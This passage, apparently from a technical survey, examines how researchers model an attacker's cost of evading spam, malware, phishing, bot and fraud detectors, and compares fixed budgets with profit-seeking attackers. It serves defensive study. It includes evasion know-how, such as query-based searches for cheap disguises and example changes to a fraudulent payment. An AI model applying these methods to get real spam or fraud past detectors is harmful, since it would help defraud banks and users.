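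| Filter | Words to choose from | Median changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| maximum entropy | 1,000 most frequent | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

Maximum entropy is another way of learning the weights of a linear filter. No disguise cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. This excludes the runs in which the spammer never found a first feature that mattered, 16 percent for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy.

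This model assigns no cost to queries. A spammer who sent 261,000 test messages to disguise one advertisement by changing 23 words would have put far more effort into the tests than into the words. The tests might help with later messages, but the cost function covers only changes to the current one. With the costs and gains that Dalvi and colleagues set, 23 changes cost more than the 20 units a delivered message earns, so that spammer would have left the median message unchanged.

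### Changes that are cheap in one direction only

A linear cost is the same whether the attacker raises or lowers a feature. This is often badly wrong for malware. An author can easily add unused functions to the list of library functions a program imports, but removing one the program needs might break it. The reverse is true of digital signatures, since anyone can strip Microsoft's signature from a file but a malware author can hardly obtain one.

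In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a detector around this asymmetry. They sorted yes-or-no features by whether an attacker could easily switch them on, switch them off, do both or do neither, and discarded those that were easy to change both ways. For example, they dropped IP addresses because an attacker can use a proxy. They kept 8 of the 13 feature categories at least in part. They defined each remaining feature so that the easy change raises its value, which for signatures meant recording 1 when a trusted signature is missing.

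They then trained a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature value rises. An attacker who can only raise values cannot get a flagged program through, however many changes they make. In terms of W, raising a feature value has zero cost and lowering it has infinite cost.

An ordinary linear filter lacks this protection because it can give features negative weights. Suppose the three-feature filter also subtracted 3 points for the phrase "meeting agenda", and adding the phrase cost the spammer 10 cents. The spammer would add it, keep the link, the price word and the capitals, and get through with a score of 3. A monotonic filter would not lower the score for the phrase. Microsoft says attackers routinely stuff malware with clean features to unbalance a detector, which suggests it is realistic to assume that adding features costs attackers little.

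The protection reduces detection when nobody tries to evade. Incer and colleagues trained detectors on scans made before each of five dates between 2013 and 2014, and tested them on scans made just after. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9 percent of malware with 1.0 percent false positives, while an ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6 percent with 0.9 percent. Flagging a program when either detector classifies it as malware recovers most of the loss. One such combination caught 73 percent of malware at about 1 percent false positives. Its monotonic part caught 56 percent of the malware, and an attacker could still modify the other 17 percent to evade the ordinary part.

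The guarantee depends on sorting the features correctly. Incer and colleagues sorted them by reasoning about malware and did not measure the cost of removing any of them. They describe several removals as "not trivial", which is a much weaker claim than infinite cost.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, add that the way a feature is computed can undo the asymmetry between adding and removing. An attacker who cannot remove text from a program can still reduce the share of any one character by adding others, so a detector that uses shares is vulnerable to additions alone. They also prove that any detector that withstands a given set of program changes is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitably processed features.

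Later work has tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the weakness of common Android malware detectors to summing evidence, which lets harmless additions cancel out the malicious evidence. Their detector turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, and the final stage of the detector cannot turn higher maxima into a lower score. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded it, and it did better under attack than every detector they compared it with. The attacks only added material to the app, and they accept that attackers can also remove or obfuscate code but leave that out of scope.

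In other settings the attacker can easily remove the evidence. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) study phishing websites, whose operators can tidy up an address or install a free security certificate within a day. They assign a cost of 1 unit to changes like these and 4 units to changes that take weeks, such as building up an older domain or more traffic. Making a feature look more suspicious has infinite cost. Using a public set of 11,055 websites with 30 features, they ran an exact search for the lowest-cost disguise for each page. Four types of detector, all very accurate on unaltered pages, had the same median evasion cost of 2 units.

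More sophisticated detectors did not make evasion more costly because they still used the features that cost least to change. If a share α of the flagged pages can evade detection with a single change at the lowest cost, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change, whatever the type of detector. Allagan and colleagues call this a cost floor. They also tried a set of eight features that favoured costlier ones but included the security certificate, and the median evasion cost stayed at 2.

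### Separate prices for up and down

Infinite prices are a blunt way to describe one-sided costs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, give every feature two finite prices instead, w_j for each unit of increase and w'_j for each unit of decrease:

cost = Σ_j w_j · (increase in feature j) + Σ_j w'_j · (decrease in feature j).

They applied this to links in Twitter spam, with 25 features that they rated by judgement as having negligible, low, medium or high cost in each direction. Three of them show how the ratings differ:

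| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| distance covered by the chain of redirecting servers | high | negligible |
| number of IP addresses per landing page | low | high |
| number of tweets from the account | negligible | medium |

Spammers use whatever servers they can get around the world, so using servers that are closer together is expensive. To use more addresses per landing page, they have to rent more servers from hosts that tolerate abuse. Sending more tweets costs little money but makes the account easier to notice, and the cost rating includes the risk of losing the account.

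Chen and colleagues used the ratings to limit how far an attacker could move each feature, and trained sets of decision trees to withstand the worst moves within those limits. They then calculated the lowest-cost evasion of each detector, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 for features rated negligible, low and medium cost, and infinity for those rated high. The detector that did best on this measure raised the average cost from 0.010 to 0.106, or 10.6 times. Its accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.5 percent, and its false positive rate rose from 0.9 to 4.1 percent. The costs are in scaled feature units, so they don't show whether Twitter spam would still be profitable.

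An earlier training method, which lets the attacker move every feature equally far, produced a detector with an even higher evasion cost, 0.156, but it flagged 12 percent of benign links. The argument for giving each feature its own cost is therefore that it avoids defending against changes the attacker would not make, which reduces false positives. With a smaller uniform limit, the earlier method had 5.5 percent false positives, while one of Chen and colleagues' detectors was harder to evade and had only 2.7 percent.

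### What adding up leaves out

All these cost functions assume that the cost of a change does not depend on the attacker's other changes. They therefore can't represent bulk discounts, such as when a spammer writes a script to misspell one word and can reuse it on a hundred others at almost no extra cost. They also can't represent changes that reduce a message's value more together than separately. In the three-feature example, the spammer removes the price word and the capitals because the two $1 losses add up to $2. If removing both reduced the message's value by $4.50, the spammer would remove the link for $4 instead.

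Additive costs also count shared effort more than once. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of replacing one Windows function with an equivalent one, a single edit that lowers one count and raises another. Chen and colleagues' features include the distance the redirects cover and the number of countries and continents they pass through. A spammer who moved all the servers to one country would change all three features with one decision, but the formula would add a separate cost for each.

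Side effects are the remaining problem. Attackers often disguise Android malware by transplanting code from a harmless app, and Herzog and colleagues note that this code brings extra features with it. The attacker cannot add only the useful features, and some of the others may raise the score.

One remedy is to assign costs to whole actions instead of features. Chen and colleagues mention a model by Kulynych and others in which each possible input is a point in a network and each action is a link between two points, with its own cost. The lowest-cost way to evade the classifier is then the lowest-cost route to an input it accepts. This can represent discounts, shared effort and side effects, but someone has to work out the cost of every link.

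## Costs measured as distance

Pricing every feature or every action takes a great many figures, and few defenders have them. Many modellers therefore make the attacker pay for distance. The further the disguised input lies from the original, the more it costs:

c(x, x') = φ(‖x' − x‖).

The norm ‖x' − x‖ is a single number that measures the overall size of a list of changes. The function φ converts that size into a cost that never falls as the size grows.

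A plain distance needs only one price per unit of movement, instead of two prices for every feature. It also makes the mathematics easier. Brückner and colleagues prove that their simultaneous-move game has a Nash equilibrium if, among other conditions, the sender's cost function curves upwards everywhere and has no corners. The squared straight-line distance meets that condition, but a cost proportional to distance does not, because it rises in a straight line from a corner at zero.

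Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, restrict their method to convex costs, such as linear or quadratic ones, so that a standard solver can compute how each person responds to a classifier. Training can then account for how that response shifts as the classifier's weights change.

### Four ways to measure a change

The common distances agree on the cost of moving one feature by one unit and disagree on almost everything else.

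| Distance | How to compute it | One feature by 1 | One feature by 2 | Two features by 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the sizes of the changes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| squared L2 | square the changes and add them | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| L∞ | take the largest change | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each distance measure implies something about how the attacker works. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) uses L1 when each feature has its own action, so the costs of separate changes add up. It uses L2 when one action can affect several features. For example, a spammer who rewrites a paragraph changes its words, length and punctuation. Under L2, changing a second feature adds less to the total cost than changing that feature alone would.

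Under squared L2, small edits have a very low cost and large ones a very high cost. That might describe a sales pitch that still works after light editing but not after a rewrite. L∞ fits a cost measured in elapsed time when a different person works on each feature, because the job takes as long as its slowest part and changes finished sooner add nothing. Few spammers are likely to work this way.

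With yes-or-no features, some of these differences disappear. If the attacker switches k words on or off, L1 and squared L2 both equal k, L2 equals √k, and L∞ equals 1 however many words change.

The norm determines which changes give the attacker the most for a given cost, and φ determines how far the attacker will go. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld define u* as the largest distance an attacker can move at a cost of at most u. If u = 2 and cost equals distance, u* is 2. If cost is the square of distance, u* is √2, or about 1.41. They also allow φ(r) = ln(1 + r), under which each added unit of distance costs less than the last, and u* is then about 6.39.

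### Making some directions dearer

A plain norm assigns every feature the same cost per unit of change. To let costs differ between features, modellers insert a matrix Σ and measure the distance as ‖Σ^(1/2)(x' − x)‖. In the three-feature filter, where the link, the price word and the capitals cost $4, $1 and $1 to remove, Σ^(1/2) has 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies each change by its cost before the norm is taken. With the L1 norm, this gives the additive costs of the previous section, with the same cost for adding a feature as for removing it.

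The off-diagonal entries of Σ can represent shared effort, such as Gimenez and colleagues' swap of one Windows function for another, which lowers one count and raises a second. Suppose changing either count alone costs 1 unit. With L2 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.5, the swap has a squared cost of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it costs the same as changing one count. Raising both counts would cost √3 ≈ 1.73.

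This flexibility loses much of the saving in parameters. For thirty features, a diagonal Σ has 30 entries to set, and a full Σ has 465 distinct ones. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst-case theorem implies that a mistake in Σ can also ruin the detector.

### How much score the attacker can buy

For a linear detector, a distance cost leads to a short formula for the attacker's power. Let β be the list of weights and d the list of amounts by which the attacker lowers each feature. The score falls by β·d, the sum of each weight times its drop. An attacker who pays up to u, with cost equal to distance, can choose any d whose norm is at most u. Every such d is at most u times a list v of norm 1, so the largest possible fall is u times the largest value of β·v. That largest value is the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖_*:

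largest fall in score = u · ‖β‖_*.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove the general version as a lemma, with u* in place of u. With a matrix Σ, the attacker's best rate is the dual norm of Σ^(−1/2)β. If Σ is diagonal, this is the ordinary dual norm after dividing each weight by the square root of its diagonal entry in Σ.

In the three-feature filter, β = (3, 2, 1), and the attacker will accept a cost of up to 2. We assume for now that the features can take any value, including negative ones.

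- Under L1, each unit of cost moves one feature by one unit, or is split between several. The attacker does best to spend everything on the link, which has the largest weight. The dual norm is 3.
- Under L∞, one unit of cost moves all three features by one unit each. The dual norm is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.
- Under L2, the best direction is that of β itself, with each feature moving in proportion to its weight. The dual norm is √(9 + 4 + 1) = 3.74.
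- Under L1 with prices (4, 1, 1), one unit of cost buys 3/4 of a point through the link, 2 points through the price word or 1 through the capitals. The dual norm is 2.

| Cost | Link lowered by | Price word lowered by | Capitals lowered by | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 7.48 |
| L1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| L∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| L1 with prices (4, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

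The filter flags messages that score 4 points or more. It is certain to flag a message that this attacker has altered only if the original scored at least 8, if the weighted L1 cost is right, or at least 16, if the L∞ cost is right.

The last row connects the formula to the feature-by-feature models. Its dual norm, 2 points per dollar, is the rate that Dalvi and colleagues' lemma compares with the gap. Lowd and Meek's attacker would pick the price word, because it has the highest ratio of weight to price.

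The formula overstates what an attacker can do with yes-or-no features, since the spammer can remove a link only once. With a budget of 2 units, the spammer can remove at most 5 points under L1 (the link and the price word) and 3 points under the weighted version (the price word and the capitals). Brückner and colleagues accept this kind of error. They expect that letting the modelled attacker choose values between yes and no will usually make the defender more cautious than necessary, though less so than preparing for the worst case.

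### Which weights the defender should shrink

The defender can weaken the attacker by reducing the dual norm of the weights. Which weights are worth reducing depends on the distance used to measure the attacker's costs. This table shows how far the same attacker can lower the score after the defender reduces one weight by 1.

| Weights (link, price word, capitals) | L2 | L1 | L∞ | L1 with prices (4, 1, 1) |
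|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1), unchanged | 7.48 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 6.63 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 7.21 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

A defender who assumes L1 would reduce the weight on the link and gain nothing from reducing the others. With the dollar prices, reducing the link's weight achieves nothing, and the defender should reduce the weight on the price word instead. Under L∞, all three reductions help equally, so the defender would presumably start with the feature that is least useful for recognising spam. Under L2, reducing the link's weight helps most, but each of the other reductions also helps.

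Dividing all the weights and the threshold by ten would also divide the dual norm by ten, without changing any classification. The dual norm therefore matters only relative to the gap between the detector's scores for malicious and benign inputs.

Ordinary training has a way of handling this trade-off, called regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the penalty for errors. Engineers mostly use it to stop a detector from fitting accidents in the training data. The hinge loss, a common penalty for errors, is zero for a malicious example that scores at least 1 above the threshold and grows steadily below that. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add the attacker's best move. For a malicious example whose score is s above the threshold, their loss becomes

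max(0, 1 − s + u* · ‖β‖_*).

When this loss is above zero, it equals the usual expression plus u* · ‖β‖_*. Anticipating evasion therefore amounts to regularising with the dual norm, and the penalty grows with the cost the attacker will accept.

Standard penalties on a detector's weights correspond to assumptions about the attacker's cost. The L2 penalty, which shrinks all the weights together, corresponds to an L2 cost. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to remove weak features and corresponds to an L∞ cost. An L1 cost corresponds to a penalty on only the largest absolute weight, which pushes the detector to spread its evidence over many features. If some features cost more to change than others, the penalty should apply to each weight divided by its feature's cost.

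In strategic classification, people who deserve the favourable label also move, which makes the adjusted loss non-convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a modest dual-norm penalty makes the loss convex again for any Σ. According to the proof in their appendix, an L2 penalty may have to grow in inverse proportion to the lowest price. If one feature costs 0.01 per unit, the L2 penalty may have to be a hundred times larger than at a price of 1, and it applies to every weight, including those on features that are too costly for anyone to change. When only spammers move, as in most filtering games, the adjusted loss is convex without any penalty.

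### The squared distance as a default

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call L2 by far the most common cost, sometimes in its squared form. The prediction games of Brückner and Scheffer use half the squared L2 distance, multiplied by a weight ρ that sets how expensive changes are. In the simplest version, the sender wants the lowest possible score and minimises

w·x' + (ρ/2) · ‖x' − x‖²,

where w is the filter's list of weights. The answer is x' = x − w/ρ. Every feature moves in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. With weights (3, 2, 1) and ρ = 7, the score falls by exactly 2 points.

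This sender gains from every reduction in a message's score, so it faces no all-or-nothing decision. It moves every message by the same amount, including those that already pass and those that have no chance of passing. The defender's best reply is a known method, a support vector machine with uneven margins. An ordinary support vector machine is trained to place both spam and legitimate mail at least 1 unit from the threshold. In this version, the margin is 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail, where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. As the cost of changing messages becomes very high, κ shrinks to zero and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

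In a second version, the sender cares less about the score the lower it already is, so legitimate mail hardly moves. Brückner and Scheffer counted the word edits that this version predicts per message:

| Weight on the cost of change, ρ | Words added to spam | Words deleted from spam | Words added to other mail | Words deleted from other mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
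| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The modelled spammer deletes more words than it adds at every value of ρ, because a distance-based cost is the same for deleting a word as for adding one. Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding spammer could not delete words.

### Separable costs

Hardt and colleagues use a form of cost in which direction matters. In the simplest case each input has a cost of its own, g(x), however the sender arrived at it, and moving costs only the difference. A household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 pays for 50 more books. A household with 100 pays nothing to look like one with 50. The general form, which they call separable, allows two different functions:

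c(x, x') = max(0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)).

They also require that every value of c₁ occurs among the values of c₂, so that each sender has at least one free option.

With this cost, the best detector is a threshold on c₂. If getting through is worth G, an input x gets through when the detector passes some x' for which c₂(x') − c₁(x) is less than G. For every x, the passing input with the lowest c₂ costs the least to reach. If that lowest value is m, x gets through exactly when c₁(x) > m − G, and nothing else about the detector affects the outcome. The defender can therefore replace any detector with one that passes every input whose c₂ is at least m, and the same senders will succeed. The defender only has to choose m, by trying the possible values on labelled examples.

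Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone responds to the detector, but the argument still holds when legitimate senders do not respond and c₁ and c₂ are the same function. The replacement detector passes at least everything the old one passed, so false positives cannot rise, and the same spam gets through.

The three-feature filter is already a detector of this kind. If each message gets a cost score of $4 for a missing link, plus $1 for a missing price word and $1 for missing capitals, the filter passes exactly those messages that score $2 or more. That minimum is too low to deter the spammer, who gains $5 from delivery. Raising it to $5 would stop this spammer, who would at best break even, but it is equivalent to lowering the filter's score threshold from 4 to 3, which causes more false positives.

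In the linear version, where the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the detector gives each feature the same weight as the cost function does. How well a feature distinguishes spam from legitimate mail affects only the threshold, because the attacker could fake at no cost any evidence that does not reflect the cost weights.

In the linear version, increases and decreases cancel out, which makes this form of the cost doubtful. In Hardt and colleagues' experiment with review spam, reducing the number of URLs by one standard deviation costs 1 unit, and so does raising the number of followers by one standard deviation. Taken literally, a spammer who reduces the URLs by that amount and also loses one standard deviation of followers has a total cost of zero. This makes sense if the cost is the lost value of the finished message and one feature can make up for another, but not if the cost is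 effort, because losing followers does not recover the effort spent gaining them.

The form also excludes every ordinary distance, because a distance is the same in both directions. If c₁ and c₂ are the same function and moving from x to x' has a positive cost, moving back must cost nothing. This is also true when c₁ and c₂ differ, as long as staying put costs nothing. For the same reason, the form excludes separate positive costs for raising and lowering a feature, like those that Chen and colleagues assigned to Twitter links.

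Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable costs, which covers an attacker who can choose the cheapest of a few routes. Any cost function on a finite set of inputs can be written this way with enough routes, but the running time grows exponentially with their number. For general distances, they prove that even approximating the best detector is NP-hard. Their proof uses only two distances, 1.5 and 2.5. The gain is 2, so an attacker will move the shorter distance but not the longer one, and the hard part is working out which inputs are close enough for each attacker to move to. The result applies to arbitrary distances between members of a population and does not rule out fast methods for special cases, such as a linear detector with an L2 cost.

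### Similar inputs and easy changes

The main objection to distance costs is that a distance measures how similar two inputs are, not how hard it is to turn one into the other. Malware authors can hardly ever add a trusted signature, for example, even though it is a single feature. A large change can also be easy. Hardt and colleagues remark that most of the features in their review data are technically easy to change, so a spammer can make a review much longer with almost no effort.

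Distances also depend on the units. If a detector records the age of a web domain in years, ageing it by a year is a move of 1, but if it records the age in days, the move is 365. Modellers often put features on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. But the standard deviation measures how much a feature varies across the data, which may have little to do with how hard it is to change. Hardt and colleagues standardised their 15 features and still assigned cost coefficients by hand, which they describe as "rather arbitrary".

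A third difficulty is that common distance costs let the attacker move in any direction, including towards combinations of features that no real input has. Levanon and Rosenfeld address this by learning the surface near which real data lie and letting inputs move only along a flat approximation to it. Their method can also measure distance in a neural network's internal representation, which they consider sensible when its dimensions correspond to real properties that people can change.

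Distance is easiest to defend as a stand-in for effort when all the features share a unit. In a spam filter whose features are the presence or absence of words, squared L2 counts the words added or deleted, which is a plausible first estimate of a spammer's work. Brückner and Scheffer tested filters built on this assumption against real mail that arrived after the training period, in four collections. Across 80 comparisons, the version that assumes legitimate mail hardly changes did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 and significantly worse in 6. It had little advantage on the one collection that covered only a few months, which they attribute to the mail barely changing in that time.

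The experiment is stronger evidence for anticipating some change than for using this particular distance, because none of the competing filters assigned separate costs to individual words. Words are also an imperfect common unit, since a spammer can drop a greeting more easily than the product's name. A table that mixes account ages, payment amounts and countries has no common unit at all.

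## Fixed budgets compared with profit

A cost function assigns a cost to each disguise. The modeller must also decide how much cost the attacker will accept, and researchers have represented this in the attacker's problem in three ways.

### Three statements of the attacker's problem

The oldest version looks for the cheapest disguise that works:

minimise c(x, x') subject to f(x') = benign.

Dalvi and colleagues' minimum cost camouflage and Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost both give the lowest cost of getting one item past the detector. Neither specifies whether the attacker would accept that cost.

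A second version gives the attacker a budget, ε, and asks how much damage it can buy:

maximise damage(x') subject to c(x, x') ≤ ε.

Damage may mean that the item gets through, or it may measure how wrong the detector is, for example by how low the detector scores the item.

The remaining version is the best-response formula, in which the attacker maximises profit, the gain minus the cost.

If every disguise brings the same gain, the lowest cost of evading determines whether the attacker evades in all three models. An attacker with a fixed budget ε evades if that cost is at most ε, and a profit-seeking attacker evades if it is less than the gain.

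The cheapest way to evade the three-feature filter is to remove the price word and the capitals, which costs $2. A spammer with a $3 budget can afford this and does it no matter how much the message is worth. A profit-seeking spammer does it only if the message earns more than $2. The table adds a stricter filter, which flags scores of 3 or more and forces the spammer to remove the link and one other feature.

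| Message earns | Filter flags scores of | Least cost of evading | Spammer with a $3 budget | Profit-seeking spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 or more | $2 | evades and loses $1 | leaves it alone |
| $5 | 4 or more | $2 | evades and keeps $3 | evades and keeps $3 |
| $5 | 3 or more | $5 | cannot evade | leaves it alone |
| $40 | 3 or more | $5 | cannot evade | evades and keeps $35 |

The two models agree on the $5 message. For the $1 message, the budget model predicts a disguise that no sensible spammer would make, and a defender who believed this might accept extra false positives to stop it. The mistake in the last row is more dangerous, because the stricter filter would pass any test against a $3 budget but still let the most lucrative spam through.

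How a model defines damage also affects how much the attacker spends. Against the original filter, a spammer who has $5 and wants the lowest possible score spends all of it removing the link and the price word, which brings the score down to 1. If the spammer only wants the message delivered, $2 is enough, and spending the other $3 would make sense only if the spammer were unsure where the threshold lay.

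### A budget counted in deletions

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the attacker delete at most K features per item. The budget is K units, each deletion costs 1 unit, and adding a feature is impossible. They needed a limit because an attacker who could delete every feature would leave the detector with no information.

Against a linear detector, the adversary deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct label. If those contributions add up to s, the loss on the item is

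max(0, 1 − m + s),

where m is the item's score in the direction of its correct label. This is the hinge loss from the distance models, with s in place of the dual-norm term. Here the term varies from item to item, since the adversary can delete only what an item contains. As with an L1 cost, training against this adversary pushes the detector to spread its evidence.

The three-feature filter fails at K = 1 because deleting the link lowers the score to 3. A filter that gave each feature 2 points and kept the threshold at 4 would withstand any single deletion. But it would not raise the cost of evasion at the dollar prices, where the spammer already preferred to keep the link. Removing the price word and the capitals would still cost $2 and get the message through.

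K is also hard to interpret as an estimate of the attacker's effort. Globerson and Roweis chose it by trying values on held-out data with as many features deleted as in the test data. When they deleted 50 pixels at random from images of handwritten digits, the best K for telling a 4 from a 7 was 25. They did not expect K to equal the number of deleted pixels, because the classifier is trained against the worst deletions and the test deletions were random.

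With only 50 training messages, their filter made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine on a public collection of 4,601 emails, even before any features were deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it also made fewer errors until about 20 features were missing. With more features missing, neither method beat giving every message the more common label.

More recent work on tabular data mostly sets the budget as a distance. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) limits the norm of the change to ε and also requires the result to be a valid record, so fixed features cannot change and numerical relations between features must hold. *CaFA* (2025) limits a scaled L∞ distance and then minimises the number of features changed, as a stand-in for the attacker's effort and expense. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still uses an L∞ budget for its evasion tests.

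### Cost in place of imperceptibility

Distance budgets became prominent through research on images, where the attacker alters pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that this idea of an imperceptible change does not carry over to tables of payments or loan applications.

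Imperceptibility often has no clear meaning in fraud detection. For example, it is hard to say whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Even where imperceptibility has a meaning, it may not matter. If a thief evades a fraud detector by raising the payment from $200 to $2,000, the bank still loses the money, even though the change is obvious.

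One proposal is to limit the attacker by how much they have to spend. A cost can cover features that are not numbers, and it grows as the attacker changes more features. Separate limits on each feature do not capture that growth. Early work such as Lowd and Meek's used costs, but researchers largely switched to distances once attacks on image classifiers became the main subject.

In slides for a conference talk, Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent payment of $267. To avoid detection, the thief changes the card type for $20, the email address for 50 cents and the billing country for $14. These changes cost $34.50 in total and leave a profit of $232.50. A model that limits the attacker to a budget of $30 would exclude this attack even though it is profitable.

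### Profit as a budget for each item

Suppose the attacker wants a profit of at least τ from each item. If the disguise does not alter the gain g(x), the condition rearranges into a budget:

g(x) − c(x, x') ≥ τ
c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ.

Wanting a profit of at least τ is the same as having a budget of g(x) − τ for each item x, where g(x) is the gain from that item. A thief who wants at least $50 would spend up to $217 on a $267 payment and up to $10 on a $60 one, and would skip a $40 one. A method built for fixed budgets can therefore handle a minimum profit if it is given a separate budget for each item.

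An attacker who needs only a profit of τ is less demanding than one who maximises profit. With τ = $1, the spammer with the $5 message has a $4 budget and would accept either removing the link for $4 or making the two small edits for $2. When τ is zero, both attackers get the same items through, apart from those that exactly break even, but the items may be altered differently. Kireev and colleagues also tried an attacker who maximises profit under one fixed budget, but in preliminary experiments the results hardly differed from those with the fixed budget alone.

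The rearrangement fails if the disguise changes the gain. One of the slides shows the $267 payment cut to $28. If the cut gets the payment past the detector, the thief pays nothing for the change but loses $239 of the gain. The budget then depends on the disguise, much as in the model of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, where altered items earn less.

### Dollar prices for three datasets

Kireev and colleagues tested these ideas on three public datasets.

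| Dataset | Contents | Detector's task | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | over 3,400 Twitter accounts | spot bots | number of followers |
| IEEECIS | about 600,000 payments | spot fraud | amount of the payment |
| HomeCredit | about 300,000 loan applications | predict default | amount of the loan |

The costs come mostly from hypothetical scenarios and partly from darknet prices. For the Twitter accounts, changing the number of likes or retweets per tweet costs 2.5 cents, and changing how often the account tweets or replies costs $2. For the payments, the thief can change three features. Software that disguises the device costs 10 cents, an address at another email provider costs 20 cents because registering one is hard to automate, and a card of a different type costs $20, roughly its darknet price.

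A loan applicant can change 28 of the 33 features the detector uses. Applying on a different weekday costs 10 cents, and a new phone number costs $10. Transferring a car to someone else until the loan comes through costs $100. Changes that need forged documents, such as a fake diploma, or a lasting change of status cost $1,000. Each extra dollar of income costs a dollar.

Credit scores get a formula of their own, based on "piggybacking", in which someone with a good credit record shares it for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that the helper has the top score of 1 and that each round moves the buyer's score halfway to 1. Raising a score from x to x' then costs

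C · log₂[(1 − x) / (1 − x')],

with C set at $10,000 per round. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one round, and so does moving from 0.9 to 0.95. They acknowledge that nobody outside the credit agencies knows how the scores really respond.

The gains are specified more crudely than the costs. Subtracting dollars from followers values each follower at one dollar, and counting the whole loan as gain assumes that the borrower never repays any of it. The paper suggests that a modeller could subtract the expected loss from detection, but its experiments use the amounts in the table without this adjustment.

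### What the attacks earned

The simulated attacker can submit any version of an item and see the detector's score. At each step, the search tries every change of a single feature and picks the one that lowers the score most per dollar. This greedy method can overpay, as the spammer who started with the price word did. On the payments, the median overpayment was zero compared with an exact search for the cheapest disguise, though a few disguises cost more than a hundred times the minimum.

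The table shows the share of correctly labelled items that the attacker got mislabelled, averaged over three kinds of detector with no special defence.

| Dataset | Smaller fixed budget | Larger fixed budget | Budget equal to the item's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | 45% at $10 | 57% at $30 | 56% |
| TwitterBot | 80% at $1,000 | 85% at $10,000 | 22% |

For the payments, the $30 budget and the profit rule give almost the same result. Changing all three features costs $20.30, so a $30 budget covers every possible disguise, as does the gain from any payment above $20.30. For the Twitter accounts, the two rules give very different results. A $1,000 budget gets 80 percent of accounts past the classifier, but for most of those the disguise costs more than the account is worth by the study's own measure.

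The attacks could be very profitable. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, the attacker could disguise almost every payment in the test and earned about $125 on average from each success. On HomeCredit, the average gain per success was between $400,000 and $600,000, mostly because the loans are large.

These averages leave out failed attempts and any expense of the search. Kireev and colleagues note that generating a disguise takes thousands of queries to the detector. A real thief might have to send many of those queries to the bank as payments, and the bank could notice.

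### Training against the wrong attacker

To defend the detectors, Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the detector learns from items that a simulated attacker has already disguised. A full search for every training item would take too long, so they sped it up by letting categories take in-between values, such as a card that is half Visa and half MasterCard. They gave the simulated attacker either one fixed budget or the item-specific budget g(x) − τ, then tested each detector against both kinds of attacker.

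| Training assumes | Tested against | Payments (IEEECIS) | Loans (HomeCredit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed budget | fixed budget | works unless the attacker spends more than assumed | same |
| fixed budget | profit-seeker | helps, and more so at larger budgets | little help, and at ε = 4,000 the average profit rose |
| profit-seeker | profit-seeker | stops attackers who want at least the assumed profit | large reduction, though incomplete at some settings |
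| profit-seeker | fixed budget | helps | helps, even when training assumes a very high τ |

They conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim should train against a profit-seeker. One result makes this seem possible without losing accuracy: training on HomeCredit with τ set at $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40 percent and left accuracy unchanged. But at that setting the attacker has a budget only for applications for more than $1 million, so training protects only the few largest loans.

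Training with a fixed budget probably failed on HomeCredit as much because the budget was too small as because it was fixed. An attacker who wants $300,000 from a $500,000 loan will spend up to $200,000, fifty times the $4,000 budget used in training. On the payments data, where a $30 budget already buys everything, training with a fixed budget helped against profit-seeking attackers.

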